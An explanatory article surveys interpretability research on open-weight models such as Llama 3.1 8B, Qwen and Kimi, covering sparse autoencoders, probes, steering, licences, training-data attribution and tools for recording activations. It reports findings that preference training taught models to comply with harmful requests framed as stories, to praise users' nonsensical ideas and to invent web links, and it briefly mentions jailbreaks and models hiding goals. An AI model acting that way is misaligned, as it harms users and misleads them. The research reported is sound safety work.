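# Interpretability research on Llama, Qwen and other large open-weight models

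## Open-weight models and the basic tools for studying them

Interpretability is the study of what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys mechanistic interpretability, the branch that works directly with the numbers a model computes while it runs and the trained parameters, or weights, that produce them. Customers of a closed model can see neither, because they only send text to a company's server and receive text back. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, the tokenizer and the code to run it. Given enough hardware, a researcher can record every intermediate number in such a model and change any of them.

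Developers of open-weight models usually don't release the training data. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, offers its trillion-parameter Kimi K2.6 for download but has not disclosed the data or methods behind it, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Kimi K2.6 Challenges Open-Weights Champs*. A fully open model comes with its data, training code and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Few large models are fully open, which limits the questions researchers can settle by studying them.

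### Inside a transformer

Almost all of these models are transformers. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. In Llama 3.1 8B, an eight-billion-parameter model that Meta released in July 2024, each vector has 4,096 entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 in this model. Each layer reads from a token's running vector and adds its result to it. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream.

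A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens: for each token it calculates how relevant the earlier ones are and brings in a weighted mix of what they carry. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then works on each token separately. It expands the vector into a wider row of units called neurons, applies a nonlinear function and compresses the result back to the original width. If h is the residual stream as it enters the layer, and one leaves out some rescaling, the layer computes

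h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. An activation is the vector the model computes for a given token at a given layer. Researchers can take it from the residual stream, the attention output or the MLP output.

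Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI introduced in July 2026, uses a different design. A standard transformer adds each layer's output to the running sum with equal weight, whereas K3's layers learn how much to draw from each earlier block of layers, as DeepLearning.AI's *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* explains. Tools that assume an equal-weight sum probably need adapting before they work on K3.

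### Kinds of model

Pretraining on a large body of text produces a base model, which continues the text a user supplies. Further training turns it into an instruct model, which follows instructions, holds a conversation and declines some requests. Meta released Llama 3.1 8B in both versions, but Llama 3.3 70B only as an instruct model.

A reasoning model has had further training, much of it on problems with checkable answers, and writes a long chain of thought before it replies. DeepSeek R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is the open-weight reasoning model that interpretability researchers have studied most. DeepSeek also trained smaller models on text that R1 had written, a process called distillation. One of these was Llama 3.1 8B, which therefore exists in base, instruct and distilled versions. Researchers can compare the internals of these versions to find what the extra training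 changed, which is called model diffing.

Most of the largest models are mixtures of experts (MoE). An MoE layer replaces the single MLP of an ordinary layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 has 512 experts in each such layer. Each token passes through ten that the router selects and one that all tokens share, according to *阿里正式开放Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B模型权重* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Only 95 billion of the model's 2.4 trillion parameters are active for any one token. The number of active parameters determines how much arithmetic each token requires, but researchers still need enough memory for all 2.4 trillion.

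### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers can sometimes find a model's concepts in single neurons, but one neuron often responds strongly to several unrelated concepts. Barez and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic if it responds this way and altering it also shifts the model's behaviour on each of those concepts.

The usual explanation is superposition. Models seem to represent more concepts than they have dimensions. He, Shu and colleagues (2024) describe the hypothesis in *Llama Scope*, a set of dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B. It treats an activation as a sum of independent features, each of which is a direction, and the distance along that direction gives the strength of the concept. It also holds that only a few features are active at any time, although there are more features in total than dimensions.

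For example, a two-dimensional space can hold three features whose directions lie 120 degrees apart. If only the first is active, with strength 1, a reading along its own direction gives 1 and a reading along either of the others gives −0.5. Setting negative readings to zero removes this error, so two dimensions can represent three features without confusion when only one is active. If the first and second are both active with strength 1, each reads 0.5, half its true strength. A space of thousands of dimensions has room for an enormous number of directions that barely overlap, so crowding causes little error as long as few features are active at once.

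Superposition remains a hypothesis, which He and colleagues call a valuable framework while citing evidence against parts of it. For example, Engels and colleagues found that language models represent the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can capture.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo the crowding. Researchers run a large amount of text through the model, collect the activations at one site, and train a small second network to rebuild each activation from a few entries of a large learned dictionary. For an activation x with D numbers and a dictionary of F features, the SAE computes

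f(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The encoder matrix W_enc has one row per feature, and each row produces one number: how strongly that feature is present. ReLU is the rule from the toy case, which sets negative values to zero. The decoder matrix W_dec has one column per feature, and that column is the feature's direction. The rebuilt activation x̂ is therefore a sum of the active directions, each multiplied by its strength, plus a fixed offset. The two vectors b_enc and b_dec are learned constants. Training makes the following loss as small as possible:

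L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |f_i(x)|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds up the strengths of all F features. The researcher sets its weight, λ. Without the penalty, a dictionary with more features than x has dimensions could rebuild x in endless ways, most of them using a great many features that stand for nothing in particular. If the penalty is too large, the SAE leaves out part of what the activation contains. Because the penalty grows with feature strength, training also pushes the strengths below their proper values. Many newer SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the K strongest features for each token.

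Each of the smaller dictionaries in *Llama Scope* has 32,768 features, eight for each of the model's 4,096 dimensions, and about 268 million weights in its two matrices. If the SAE has an L0 of 50, meaning that 50 features are active on an average token, it turns an activation of 4,096 numbers, which mean little individually, into a list of about 50 features and their strengths.

The features are unlabeled, so researchers name each one by reading the passages on which it is most active. They can also compare the decoder directions to see which features lie close together. Barez and colleagues warn that many features that look meaningful may be illusory or have no effect on the model's output.

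### Probes, steering and transcoders

Researchers train an SAE without specifying which features it should find. A probe is a simple classifier, often a logistic regression, trained to detect a property they have chosen, such as whether a statement is true. Its training data are a layer's activations, labeled for that property. If the probe succeeds, the layer contains the information, though the model may not use it.

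Steering tests whether a direction in a model's activations affects its behaviour. While the model runs, the researcher adds a direction v to the activations h, replacing h with h + αv, and checks whether the behaviour changes as α grows. The direction may come from a probe, a column of an SAE's decoder, or the difference between average activations on two contrasting sets of prompts.

A transcoder has the same form as an SAE, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input, using a small number of active features. An SAE describes the vector at only one point in the model, so a transcoder is more useful for tracing how features in one layer produce features in later ones.

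### From GPT-2 small to Kimi K3

Much of the early mechanistic work on language models used GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which runs easily on a laptop. Wang and colleagues identified the attention heads the model uses to pick the right name when completing a sentence about two people. Other researchers trained toy networks to do modular arithmetic and analyzed how they did it.

By mid-2024, researchers had trained SAEs on models with billions of parameters, but the largest SAEs were for models that outsiders could not download. According to He and colleagues, Anthropic's had up to 34 million features for one middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI's had up to 16 million for one late layer of GPT-4. Google trained SAEs for every layer of two downloadable models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. *Llama Scope* followed with SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B in October 2024, and researchers have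 since trained them for Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2.

| Model | Released | Total parameters | Active per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 2019 | 124 million | all |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 8 billion | all |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 70 billion | all |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 671 billion | 37 billion |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | about 50 billion (estimate) |

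Kimi K3 has more than 22,000 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small. Moonshot called it the largest open model in the world (Xinhua, *Alibaba unveils latest AI model with enhanced coding, reasoning capabilities*, 2026).

Researchers wanted to study larger models mainly because small ones lack the behaviours they hoped to explain. GPT-2 small cannot carry a mathematical argument through several steps and was not trained to refuse dangerous requests. It produces no chain of thought to compare with its internal computation, and nothing that resembles a plan to mislead a user. These behaviours matter for safety, and Barez and colleagues argue that testing outputs alone is a poor way to assess them, because such tests can confirm that a model has a capability but cannot verify that it lacks one, and because a model's outputs may hide its goals.

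Large models are harder to study even with enough hardware. According to the same survey, most methods for tracing a computation explain the choice of a single token and do not extend easily to behaviour that spans many tokens. R1 may write thousands of tokens before it answers. This is one reason to keep working on models like Llama 3.1 8B, which are large enough to hold a conversation and refuse requests but small enough for a university group to study layer by layer.

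### The supply of open weights in late 2026

Open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by a few months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag of each major open-weight release by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index that puts models from different years on one scale. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points, a score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models with 368 points.

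The lag has varied without an obvious trend. When their weights were released, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind closed models, DeepSeek R1 was 130 days behind, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind. The research group Epoch AI, using its own capability index, estimates an average lag of four months since January 2026. Both estimates count only closed models that were available to the public, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Outside researchers can now download a model that scores higher on Raschka's index than any closed model publicly available before September 2026.

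The Chinese companies Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, supply most of the strongest open-weight models. In the United States, Meta has returned to open releases. Much of the interpretability work of 2024 and 2025 used its Llama models, but after releasing Llama 4 in April 2025, Meta turned to closed models under the name Muse Spark. *Meta launches open AI model* (Davison, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that fits on a single consumer graphics card, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Muse Spark Open followed on October 15, with 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active.

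*Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026) presents that second release as a qualified change of policy. The conditions are in the licence. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes the model's commercial terms as limited, though they let many developers use it for free.

Alibaba, by contrast, released its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, with closed weights on November 16, 2026, as Stan (2026) reports in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*. The company had previously published the weights of only one Max-class model, Qwen3.8, in August, so Stan overstates the change by contrasting Qwen4-Max with earlier Qwen flagships in general. Alibaba's customers use a cloud version of Qwen3.8, called Qwen3.8-Max, which adds several production features to the published weights.

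## Deciding whether the weights alone can answer a question

Before studying Llama or Qwen, researchers should check whether the published files contain enough information to answer their question. They can often work out what a model computes from its weights, but rarely how training made it that way.

### What a weight-only release contains

In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) also expect an open-weight release to include a full description of the architecture, and code that computes the probability of every possible next token for any input.

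The downloaded copy never changes, so another group can repeat an experiment on the same model years later. Besides recording activations, researchers can compute the probability of any continuation, however unlikely. For any text they supply, they can also compute gradients, which measure how much a chosen output would change if each weight or activation changed slightly. They can edit the weights or train them further if the licence permits.

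Developers usually don't release the training data, the checkpoints, the optimizer state, or the order in which the model saw the data. The optimizer state is a set of running averages that the training algorithm keeps for each weight and needs to resume exactly where it stopped. Training starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed, and developers of large models hardly ever release a second run with a different seed.

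Many developers describe post-training only in outline. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate sample answers. Preference training on pairs of better and worse answers often follows, and then reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards the model for good answers. Each stage has its own data and settings, and any of them could cause a behaviour that a researcher finds in the final model.

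### Licences

Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 and 3.3 allows research, modification and redistribution. A company needs separate permission if its products had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model. Anyone who distributes a model built with Llama must begin that model's name with "Llama".

Alibaba released the Qwen3 models under Apache 2.0, which imposes very few conditions. According to Huxiu's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026), Alibaba kept that licence for the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.8 but added restrictions for large commercial users of the flagship version.

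Moonshot has tightened its terms more. The Kimi K2 licence, quoted by Willison (2026), only required a company to display the name "Kimi K2" in any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. Huxiu reports that under Kimi K3's licence, a company that sells access to the model or fine-tuning of it as a service needs a separate agreement with Moonshot once it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any 12 months. All their revenue counts, whether or not it comes from K3, but internal use is exempt.

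None of these terms stops a university group from recording activations or training an SAE. The K3 clause could affect an organization that hosts the model for outsiders to study its internals, because a large institution may pass the threshold even if it earns nothing from K3.

### Three problems with closed models

Michaelov and colleagues ask what scientists can validly infer from experiments on language models and identify three problems with using closed models.

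A provider can change or withdraw a hosted model at any time. Chen and colleagues compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on recognizing prime numbers and found differences of up to 60%. Both versions of GPT-3.5 are no longer available, so nobody can repeat the test on them. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November 2026, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), but anyone who downloaded Kimi K3 in July still has the same model. Results from the same weights can still vary with the hardware, the software version and quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits, so researchers need to report all three.

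Chat products create a credit assignment problem because they contain more than a language model. They may add a hidden system prompt, search the web, filter the output or choose tokens by an undisclosed rule. If a product refuses a request, a researcher can't tell whether the model or a filter was responsible, but with the weights, they can run the model alone.

A closed model returns only text, which is called the information restriction problem. Suppose a story says that Marissa forgot her pillow on a camping trip and filled an old sweater with something instead. A researcher testing the model's knowledge of the physical world wants to know whether it gives "leaves" a higher probability than "water". The model's top choice may be some other word, in which case its output doesn't show which of the two is more probable. Asking the model which word fits better is a different task that favours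 larger and more heavily fine-tuned models.

Their conclusions for six research goals are as follows.

| Research goal | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Showing that some system can do a task | yes | yes |
| Generating solutions that people can check | yes | yes |
| Evaluating a model | only in principle | yes |
| Comparing models | only in principle | yes |
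| Interpreting a model from its behaviour | only in principle | yes |
| Interpreting a model from its internals | no | sometimes |

The "yes" for evaluation is a little generous because, as Michaelov and colleagues acknowledge later in the paper, a model may have seen the test questions during training, which is hard to rule out without the training data. The "sometimes" in the last row covers a wide range of work because they count studies of how training data shapes behaviour as interpretability, along with studies of neurons and circuits. Whether the weights suffice therefore depends on the question.

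### Five questions about one model

Take Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and one property, whether a user's request is harmful.

*Does the model represent it?* The researcher collects harmful and harmless requests that are similar in topic and length, runs them through the model, and records the residual stream h after layer 16 at the last token of each request. They then train a probe on these activations:

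p(harmful) = σ(w · h + b)

Here w is a learned direction, b is a learned constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. If the probe also works on requests from a source it was not trained on, the layer contains the information. The researcher needed only the weights and some text of their own.

*Which components compute it?* Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the probe's reading splits exactly into a sum:

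w · h₁₆ = w · h₀ + Σ w · (attention outputs) + Σ w · (MLP outputs)

The sums run over the first 16 layers, and h₀ is the token's starting vector. Each layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 32 attention heads, whose outputs also add up, so the researcher can calculate how much each of the 512 heads and 16 MLPs contributes. A component may only be passing on what an earlier one computed, so the researcher also needs a causal test. The researcher runs a harmful and a harmless request, copies one component's output from the harmful run into the harmless one, and measures how much the reading changes. Testing every component takes 528 runs for each pair of requests, but gradients can approximate the results with less compute. The researcher has everything this method requires, though the answer may still be messy or wrong.

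*When in training did it appear?* To find out, the researcher would train the same kind of probe on checkpoints from many points in training and see when it begins to work. Meta released only the end of that series, and nobody can run the training backwards. Each step of training has roughly the form

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η · u(gₜ, sₜ)

where θₜ stands for the weights at step t, gₜ for the gradient on that step's batch of text, sₜ for the optimizer state, η for the step size and u for the rule that turns gradient and state into an update. Recovering θₜ from θₜ₊₁ would require the batch and the optimizer state, and Meta released neither. Comparing the base and instruct versions does show whether the property was present before post-training. It can't show where in more than 15 trillion tokens of pretraining the property arose.

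Comparing only the base and final models can also mislead. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) measures unsafe answers in twelve checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). On the SORRY-Bench test, the base model's rate of unsafe answers was 39.0%. In the branch that became the instruct model, the rate fell to 3.0% after SFT, rose during preference training and ended at 3.9% after RL. Someone with only the base and final models would see a large improvement but would have no reason to suspect that preference training had made the model less safe.

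*Which documents caused it?* A document caused a behaviour, in the usual sense, if training without it would have weakened the behaviour. Retraining once per document is out of the question, so researchers estimate the effect with influence functions:

influence(d) ≈ ∇L_X · H⁻¹ ∇L_d

Influence functions estimate how much a training document contributed to a model's behaviour. They combine the gradients, with respect to the weights, of the model's loss on the document and on examples of the behaviour with the curvature of the loss over the training data. With Llama's weights, a researcher can compute the gradient for any document they have. But they don't know whether Meta trained on that document, can't score documents they lack, and can't compute the curvature properly without the training set. Researchers can sometimes infer parts of a model's training data from its weights, but nowhere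 near all of it. Ai2 publishes Olmo's training data, and its *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes a study by Matlin and Chakraborty that used influence functions to trace the model's social reasoning to the kinds of documents behind it.

The order of the data matters too. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared branches of a one-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model that differed only in the last stretch of pretraining and then received identical SFT and preference training. The branch given safety data in that last stretch ended up slightly less capable, a gap that the later training could not explain.

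Even with all the training data, researchers may not be able to trace a behaviour to a short list of documents. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports experiments on a scaled-down version of Olmo 3 7B's SFT stage. Many behaviours from the full stage reappeared when the model trained only on coding examples, or only on reasoning examples. The researchers' best guess is that SFT shifts the model into an assistant-like mode that includes these behaviours. Refusal was the main exception, as filtering the data affected it much more.

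A researcher can't tell from one set of weights whether a second training run would produce the same property, because no analysis of a single run can measure how much runs vary. Fine-tuning the model ten times with different seeds doesn't solve this, since all ten copies share the same pretraining. The researcher could look for the property in a Qwen3 model of similar size. Finding it there would be some evidence that it is common, but its absence could be due to the architecture, the data or the seed.

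### Generalizing from one training run

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks what would justify extending a finding from one model to another. The answer depends partly on what counts as the same mechanism. Two models may have components that do the same job but form at different times in training, sit in different layers, connect to other components differently, or involve different regions of weight or activation space.

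To see which of these similarities hold in an easy case, Trott studied attention heads that look at the token immediately before the current one. He scored each head by

R = (1/(n−1)) Σ A(i, i−1)

where A(i, i−1) is the share of attention that token i pays to its predecessor, and the sum runs from the second token of a sentence to the last, token n. He used Pythia, a family of small, fully open models, in four sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. There were nine seeds for each size, and he tested each run at 16 checkpoints.

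Heads of this kind consistently emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or two billion tokens, and the curves for models of the same size trained from different seeds had an average correlation of 0.99. Their location varied more. In the smallest model, they tended to form in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others.

If this holds for larger models, a claim about a specific head in Llama 3.1 8B probably applies only to that training run, whereas a claim that some head in the middle layers performs the function is more likely to hold elsewhere. Nobody can check the strongest result, the regularity in timing, in Llama. Trott also kept the experiment deliberately simple, measuring where the heads attend but not testing whether the models' predictions depend on them. Models of different sizes resembled each other more when both were larger, which is mildly encouraging, but 410 million parameters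 is far fewer than eight billion.

He accepts that someone who only wants to describe a particular model doesn't need to generalize. He thinks most researchers in the field want more than that, since they look for circuits that many models share.

### Describing a model and explaining it

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that describing a model isn't enough. Most mechanistic interpretability, they say, identifies the computations a finished model performs but doesn't explain why training produced them. Without that explanation, developers can't predict what another training run will produce, correct a run that is going wrong or design one that reliably produces a model with the properties they want. The paper treats those three abilities as the test of whether a science of AI is making progress.

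One of the paper's examples is neurons that respond to a single class of output. These looked like a promising way to understand networks until Leavitt and Morcos found that they harm performance. Ranadive and colleagues later showed that they are left over from early training. A researcher who saw only the finished network could easily have mistaken them for an important part of how it works. The paper also describes an experiment by Chen and colleagues, who noticed that language models develop internal syntactic structure quite suddenly. They changed when this happened during training, which is impossible with finished weights alone, and confirmed that the structure led to a later jump in grammatical ability.

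One practical reply is that people who deploy or audit Llama 3.3 70B need to know about that model, whatever a second run would have produced. They can test a probe for harmful requests on new requests, and test steering by checking whether the behaviour changes, without knowing the model's history. Biderman and colleagues discuss a version of this view, which they call safety pragmatism, and agree that short-term safeguards are often necessary. But they blame jailbreaks and similar failures on the habit of patching models after training. For example, safety training can break down after fine-tuning on harmless data, or when a user phrases a request in the past tense or writes in a language with few speakers online.

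Researchers can find every one of those failures by testing finished models, so the reply seems right about detection. Some of the field's quality checks don't need training history either. Biderman and colleagues point out that SAEs can give plausible-looking interpretations even of an untrained network, which casts doubt on what they reveal about a trained one. Anyone with the architecture code can run that comparison using a randomly initialized copy of Llama. But researchers can't tell from finished weights which change to training would have prevented a failure. The claim that patching is to blame is also hard to assess, because that would require comparison with training runs that had safety built in from the start.

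The argument for relying on the weights alone is weakest for auditing. An auditor with only the weights has to guess which behaviours to look for, and a model can have learned things that nobody would think to test. Training data helps the auditor decide what to look for first.

### Tracing behaviour to Olmo 3's preference data

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire set out to use such data to predict what preference training would teach a model before running it, and to trace the effects to individual examples. They used Dolci, a post-training dataset with about 260,000 preference pairs that Ai2 released with Olmo 3. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents how Ai2 assembled the pairs for the instruct model, including how it used a GPT model as judge, added synthetic conversations and tried to limit long-winded answers.

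The training method was direct preference optimization (DPO). For a prompt x with a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, it minimizes

L = −log σ( β [ log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)) ] )

where π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ is the probability under the model before DPO, and β is a constant. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. Anything that tends to distinguish preferred answers can therefore grow stronger, including emoji or a willingness to help with dangerous requests.

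Most of the experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, not Olmo. The team trained the base model on Dolci's SFT data, then trained an SAE with about 65,000 features on the resulting model. They grouped features that tend to be active together into 814 clusters. They then ran each pair of preferred and rejected answers through the model and calculated which answer activated more of each cluster's features. They also sorted the pairs into 512 groups by topic, without regard to which answer was preferred, and looked for clusters that were more strongly associated with preferred answers in one group than in the rest of the data.

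The predictions explained 90% of the variation in the changes measured after DPO (R² = 0.9) when the method started from features of the answers, and 58% when it started from types of prompt. The test prompts came from Dolci itself, so the figures may be lower for requests unlike the training data.

The most serious finding was that DPO on Dolci made models more likely to comply with harmful requests. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* shows that in many of the responsible examples, the user sets a dangerous request inside a story, and the preferred answer plays along while the rejected one refuses. Other clusters of examples taught the model to praise users for nonsensical ideas about physics and to add web links, nearly all of them invented, to answers on sensitive topics. Another cluster consisted of fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, where the preferred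 answer writes the scene and the rejected one declines. Training on these pairs made the model more likely to write such stories. Bhalla and colleagues measured this change in Llama 3.1 8B trained on Olmo's data, although Ai2 (2026) presents it as a change in Olmo.

The team then tried to prevent these changes. The most successful method reduced the training reward in proportion to how strongly an answer expressed the unwanted concept. Across four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, it was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones. An earlier Goodfire study, *Probe based data attribution*, had a similar result with Olmo 2 7B. It used a probe to find the preference pairs that taught the model to comply with harmful requests. Removing those pairs reduced the behaviour by 63%, and swapping their preferred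 and rejected answers reduced it by 78%. Both successes involve refusal, which was also unusually easy to trace in the data-filtering experiments on Olmo 3.

Narrower behaviours were harder to suppress. Of the four that Bhalla and colleagues targeted, only the invented links declined by a statistically reliable amount. Removing the fan fiction from the preference data didn't stop DPO from strengthening the behaviour. In the SFT data, the team found a much larger cluster of the same kind of story, which had probably taught the model the behaviour before preference training began.

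The study needed the individual preference pairs because both the prediction and the tracing start from them. It also needed the SFT data to find the likely origin of the fan fiction. Ai2's training recipes and standard evaluations let the team reproduce the training process and check that its fixes did not damage the model's general abilities. For the experiments on Olmo itself, the team could use the released checkpoints from before and after DPO as official models for comparison.

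Goodfire's method did not need pretraining data or checkpoints. Most of its results come from Llama 3.1 8B, for which Meta has released neither. Researchers can therefore answer causal questions about post-training on an open-weight base model if they do the post-training themselves with known data. The answers apply to the model they have made. Meta's own Llama 3.1 8B Instruct learned from preference data that outsiders can't inspect, so Goodfire's method can't identify the examples that shaped it.

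## Running a large model and recording its activations

Before researchers can record anything, the model has to fit in the memory of their graphics processors (GPUs). The weights take up

memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Most developers release weights at 16 bits, or two bytes, each. DeepSeek released R1 mostly at 8 bits, so its weights take about one byte per parameter. The usual GPUs in research clusters, Nvidia's A100 and H100, hold up to 80 GB each.

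| Model | Bits per parameter | Weights | Fewest 80 GB GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 | 16 GB | 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16 | 140 GB | 2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 8 | 671 GB | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16 | 810 GB | 11 |

These are minimums, because the model needs memory for more than its weights. For each token, every attention layer stores vectors called keys and values, which the model uses to process later tokens. In Llama 3.3 70B they take about 0.33 MB per token. Two GPUs have 20 GB left after loading the weights, enough for about 60,000 tokens across all the documents in progress, but the calculations also use some of that memory. Computing gradients takes much more memory, because the model must keep its intermediate results until the backward pass through all the layers is finished.

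Nine is also an awkward number of GPUs, because software usually splits a model evenly across two, four, eight or sixteen. *vLLM-Lens* (2026), a recording tool released through a UK government code repository, ran DeepSeek V3.2, the same size as R1, on sixteen H100s. Eight of Nvidia's H200s, with 141 GB each, would also hold either model.

Interpretability researchers often study small models, probably partly because of hardware limits. In *NNsight and NDIF* (2024), Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers. Of those written since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge on which guessing earns 25%. Much better open-weight models were available by then.

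### What quantization does to activations

Quantizing Llama 3.3 70B to 4 bits per weight shrinks it to about 35 GB, so it fits on one GPU. But each weight can then take only 16 values, compared with 256 at 8 bits, multiplied by a scale factor that it shares with nearby weights. Rounding the weights shifts each layer's activations, and later layers take those shifted activations as input. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small shift can also make the router select a different expert, which changes that layer's output abruptly.

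There is little direct evidence on how much quantization affects probes and dictionaries. Good benchmark scores are not enough to rule out an effect, because a quantized model may give the same answers as the original while its activations differ. To check whether a probe trained on 16-bit activations works on a 4-bit copy of the model, a researcher can run a few hundred texts through both versions and compare the probe's outputs.

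This problem is different when the developer released the model at low precision. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking, the reasoning version of Kimi K2, to run with its experts' weights at 4 bits. Activations recorded with those weights are the released model's own, and there is no more exact version to compare them with.

### Hooks in an ordinary library

PyTorch, the library in which most open-weight models run, lets a researcher attach a function called a hook to any part of a model. Whenever that part runs, the hook receives its input or output and can save or change it. In an example from Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, a hook sets three neurons in one MLP of Llama 3.1 8B to 10 while the model reads "The truth is the". This inverts the meaning of the continuation, so the model produces, for instance, "lie" rather than "truth".

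Several libraries make hooks easier to use. TransformerLens converts different models to a standard format, so the same code works on all of them. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found that this conversion made Llama 3.1 8B take about 21 seconds to load, compared with 5 or 6 seconds in three other libraries. Once the model was loaded, an experiment that copied activations between runs took about a third of a second in all four, so the researchers advise choosing a library by its features.

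Hooks give access to everything in the model, including attention patterns and gradients, and they are the easiest method to debug. For a few thousand prompts on an 8B model, a researcher rarely needs anything else. But they are slow. Hugging Face's Transformers library, which loads most released models, is about ten times slower than software built to serve them, according to the vLLM-Lens developers.

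### Remote access through NDIF

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) lets researchers work on models they can't host. Northeastern University developed it with a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois, and the US National Science Foundation funds it. Researchers write their experiments with a Python library called nnsight. Inside a marked block of code, they refer to any layer's output as though the model had already run, and can change or save it. The same block runs on their own computer or, with the setting `remote=True`, on NDIF's copy of the model.

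In the design that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues published, nnsight turns the block of code into a graph of operations that specifies where the experiment reads from the model's computation and where it writes back. The server runs the graph together with the model and returns only the values the researcher marked. Many people can share one loaded copy of the model because their experiments never change its stored weights. An older system called Petals also spreads a large model over shared machines, but it has to send activations to the researcher's computer for editing and back. NDIF was much faster on experiments that edit activations.

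NDIF saves time mostly by keeping models loaded. On a researcher's own cluster, loading time grows almost in proportion to the model's size, while NDIF adds a roughly constant communication delay. In the tests, remote runs were faster for models of about three billion parameters or more.

NDIF's *Get Started* page lists several sizes of Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek R1 models, and a status page has the full current list. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* also lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and the older GPT-J 6B, and says NDIF can load other models on demand, including checkpoints. Access is free, but NDIF's *The Fabric* says the publicly funded hardware is only for educational and research users with an affiliation or a collaborator in the United States. Others can install the same software on their own machines.

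NDIF suits experiments that return small results. One layer of a 70B Llama model produces 8,192 numbers per token, or about 16 KB at 16 bits. The last-token activations of 10,000 prompts, enough to train a probe, take up 164 MB. Training a dictionary on a billion tokens would require 16 TB of activations, which is impractical to download.

### Modified inference servers

Companies that sell access to models run them on inference servers, programs that keep GPUs as busy as possible while answering many users at once. Two of the leading open-source servers are vLLM and SGLang. When Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues wrote in 2024, these servers returned only text and probabilities, but researchers have since built several ways to read activations from them.

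The vLLM-Lens developers tested their tool by generating 1,000 answers with a 30-billion-parameter model and saving one layer's activations for every token. It was 8 times faster than hooks in Transformers and 45 times faster than TransformerLens. Recording activations slowed vLLM by about 20%. The developers had tuned the tool on the same cluster they used for the test, and expected a forthcoming version of nnsight to match its speed on a single GPU. On sixteen H100s, vLLM-Lens ran three lie-detection probes over 371 conversations with the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5 in under four and a half minutes.

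This speed comes with less flexibility, since vLLM-Lens handles only the residual stream. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM plug-in that also captures attention's queries and keys, from which a researcher can recompute how much each token attends to the others. Coverage is widest in interp-engine, which offers 34 recording points under the same names for every model. *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) reports more than 40 times the throughput of Transformers on DeepSeek V4 Flash.

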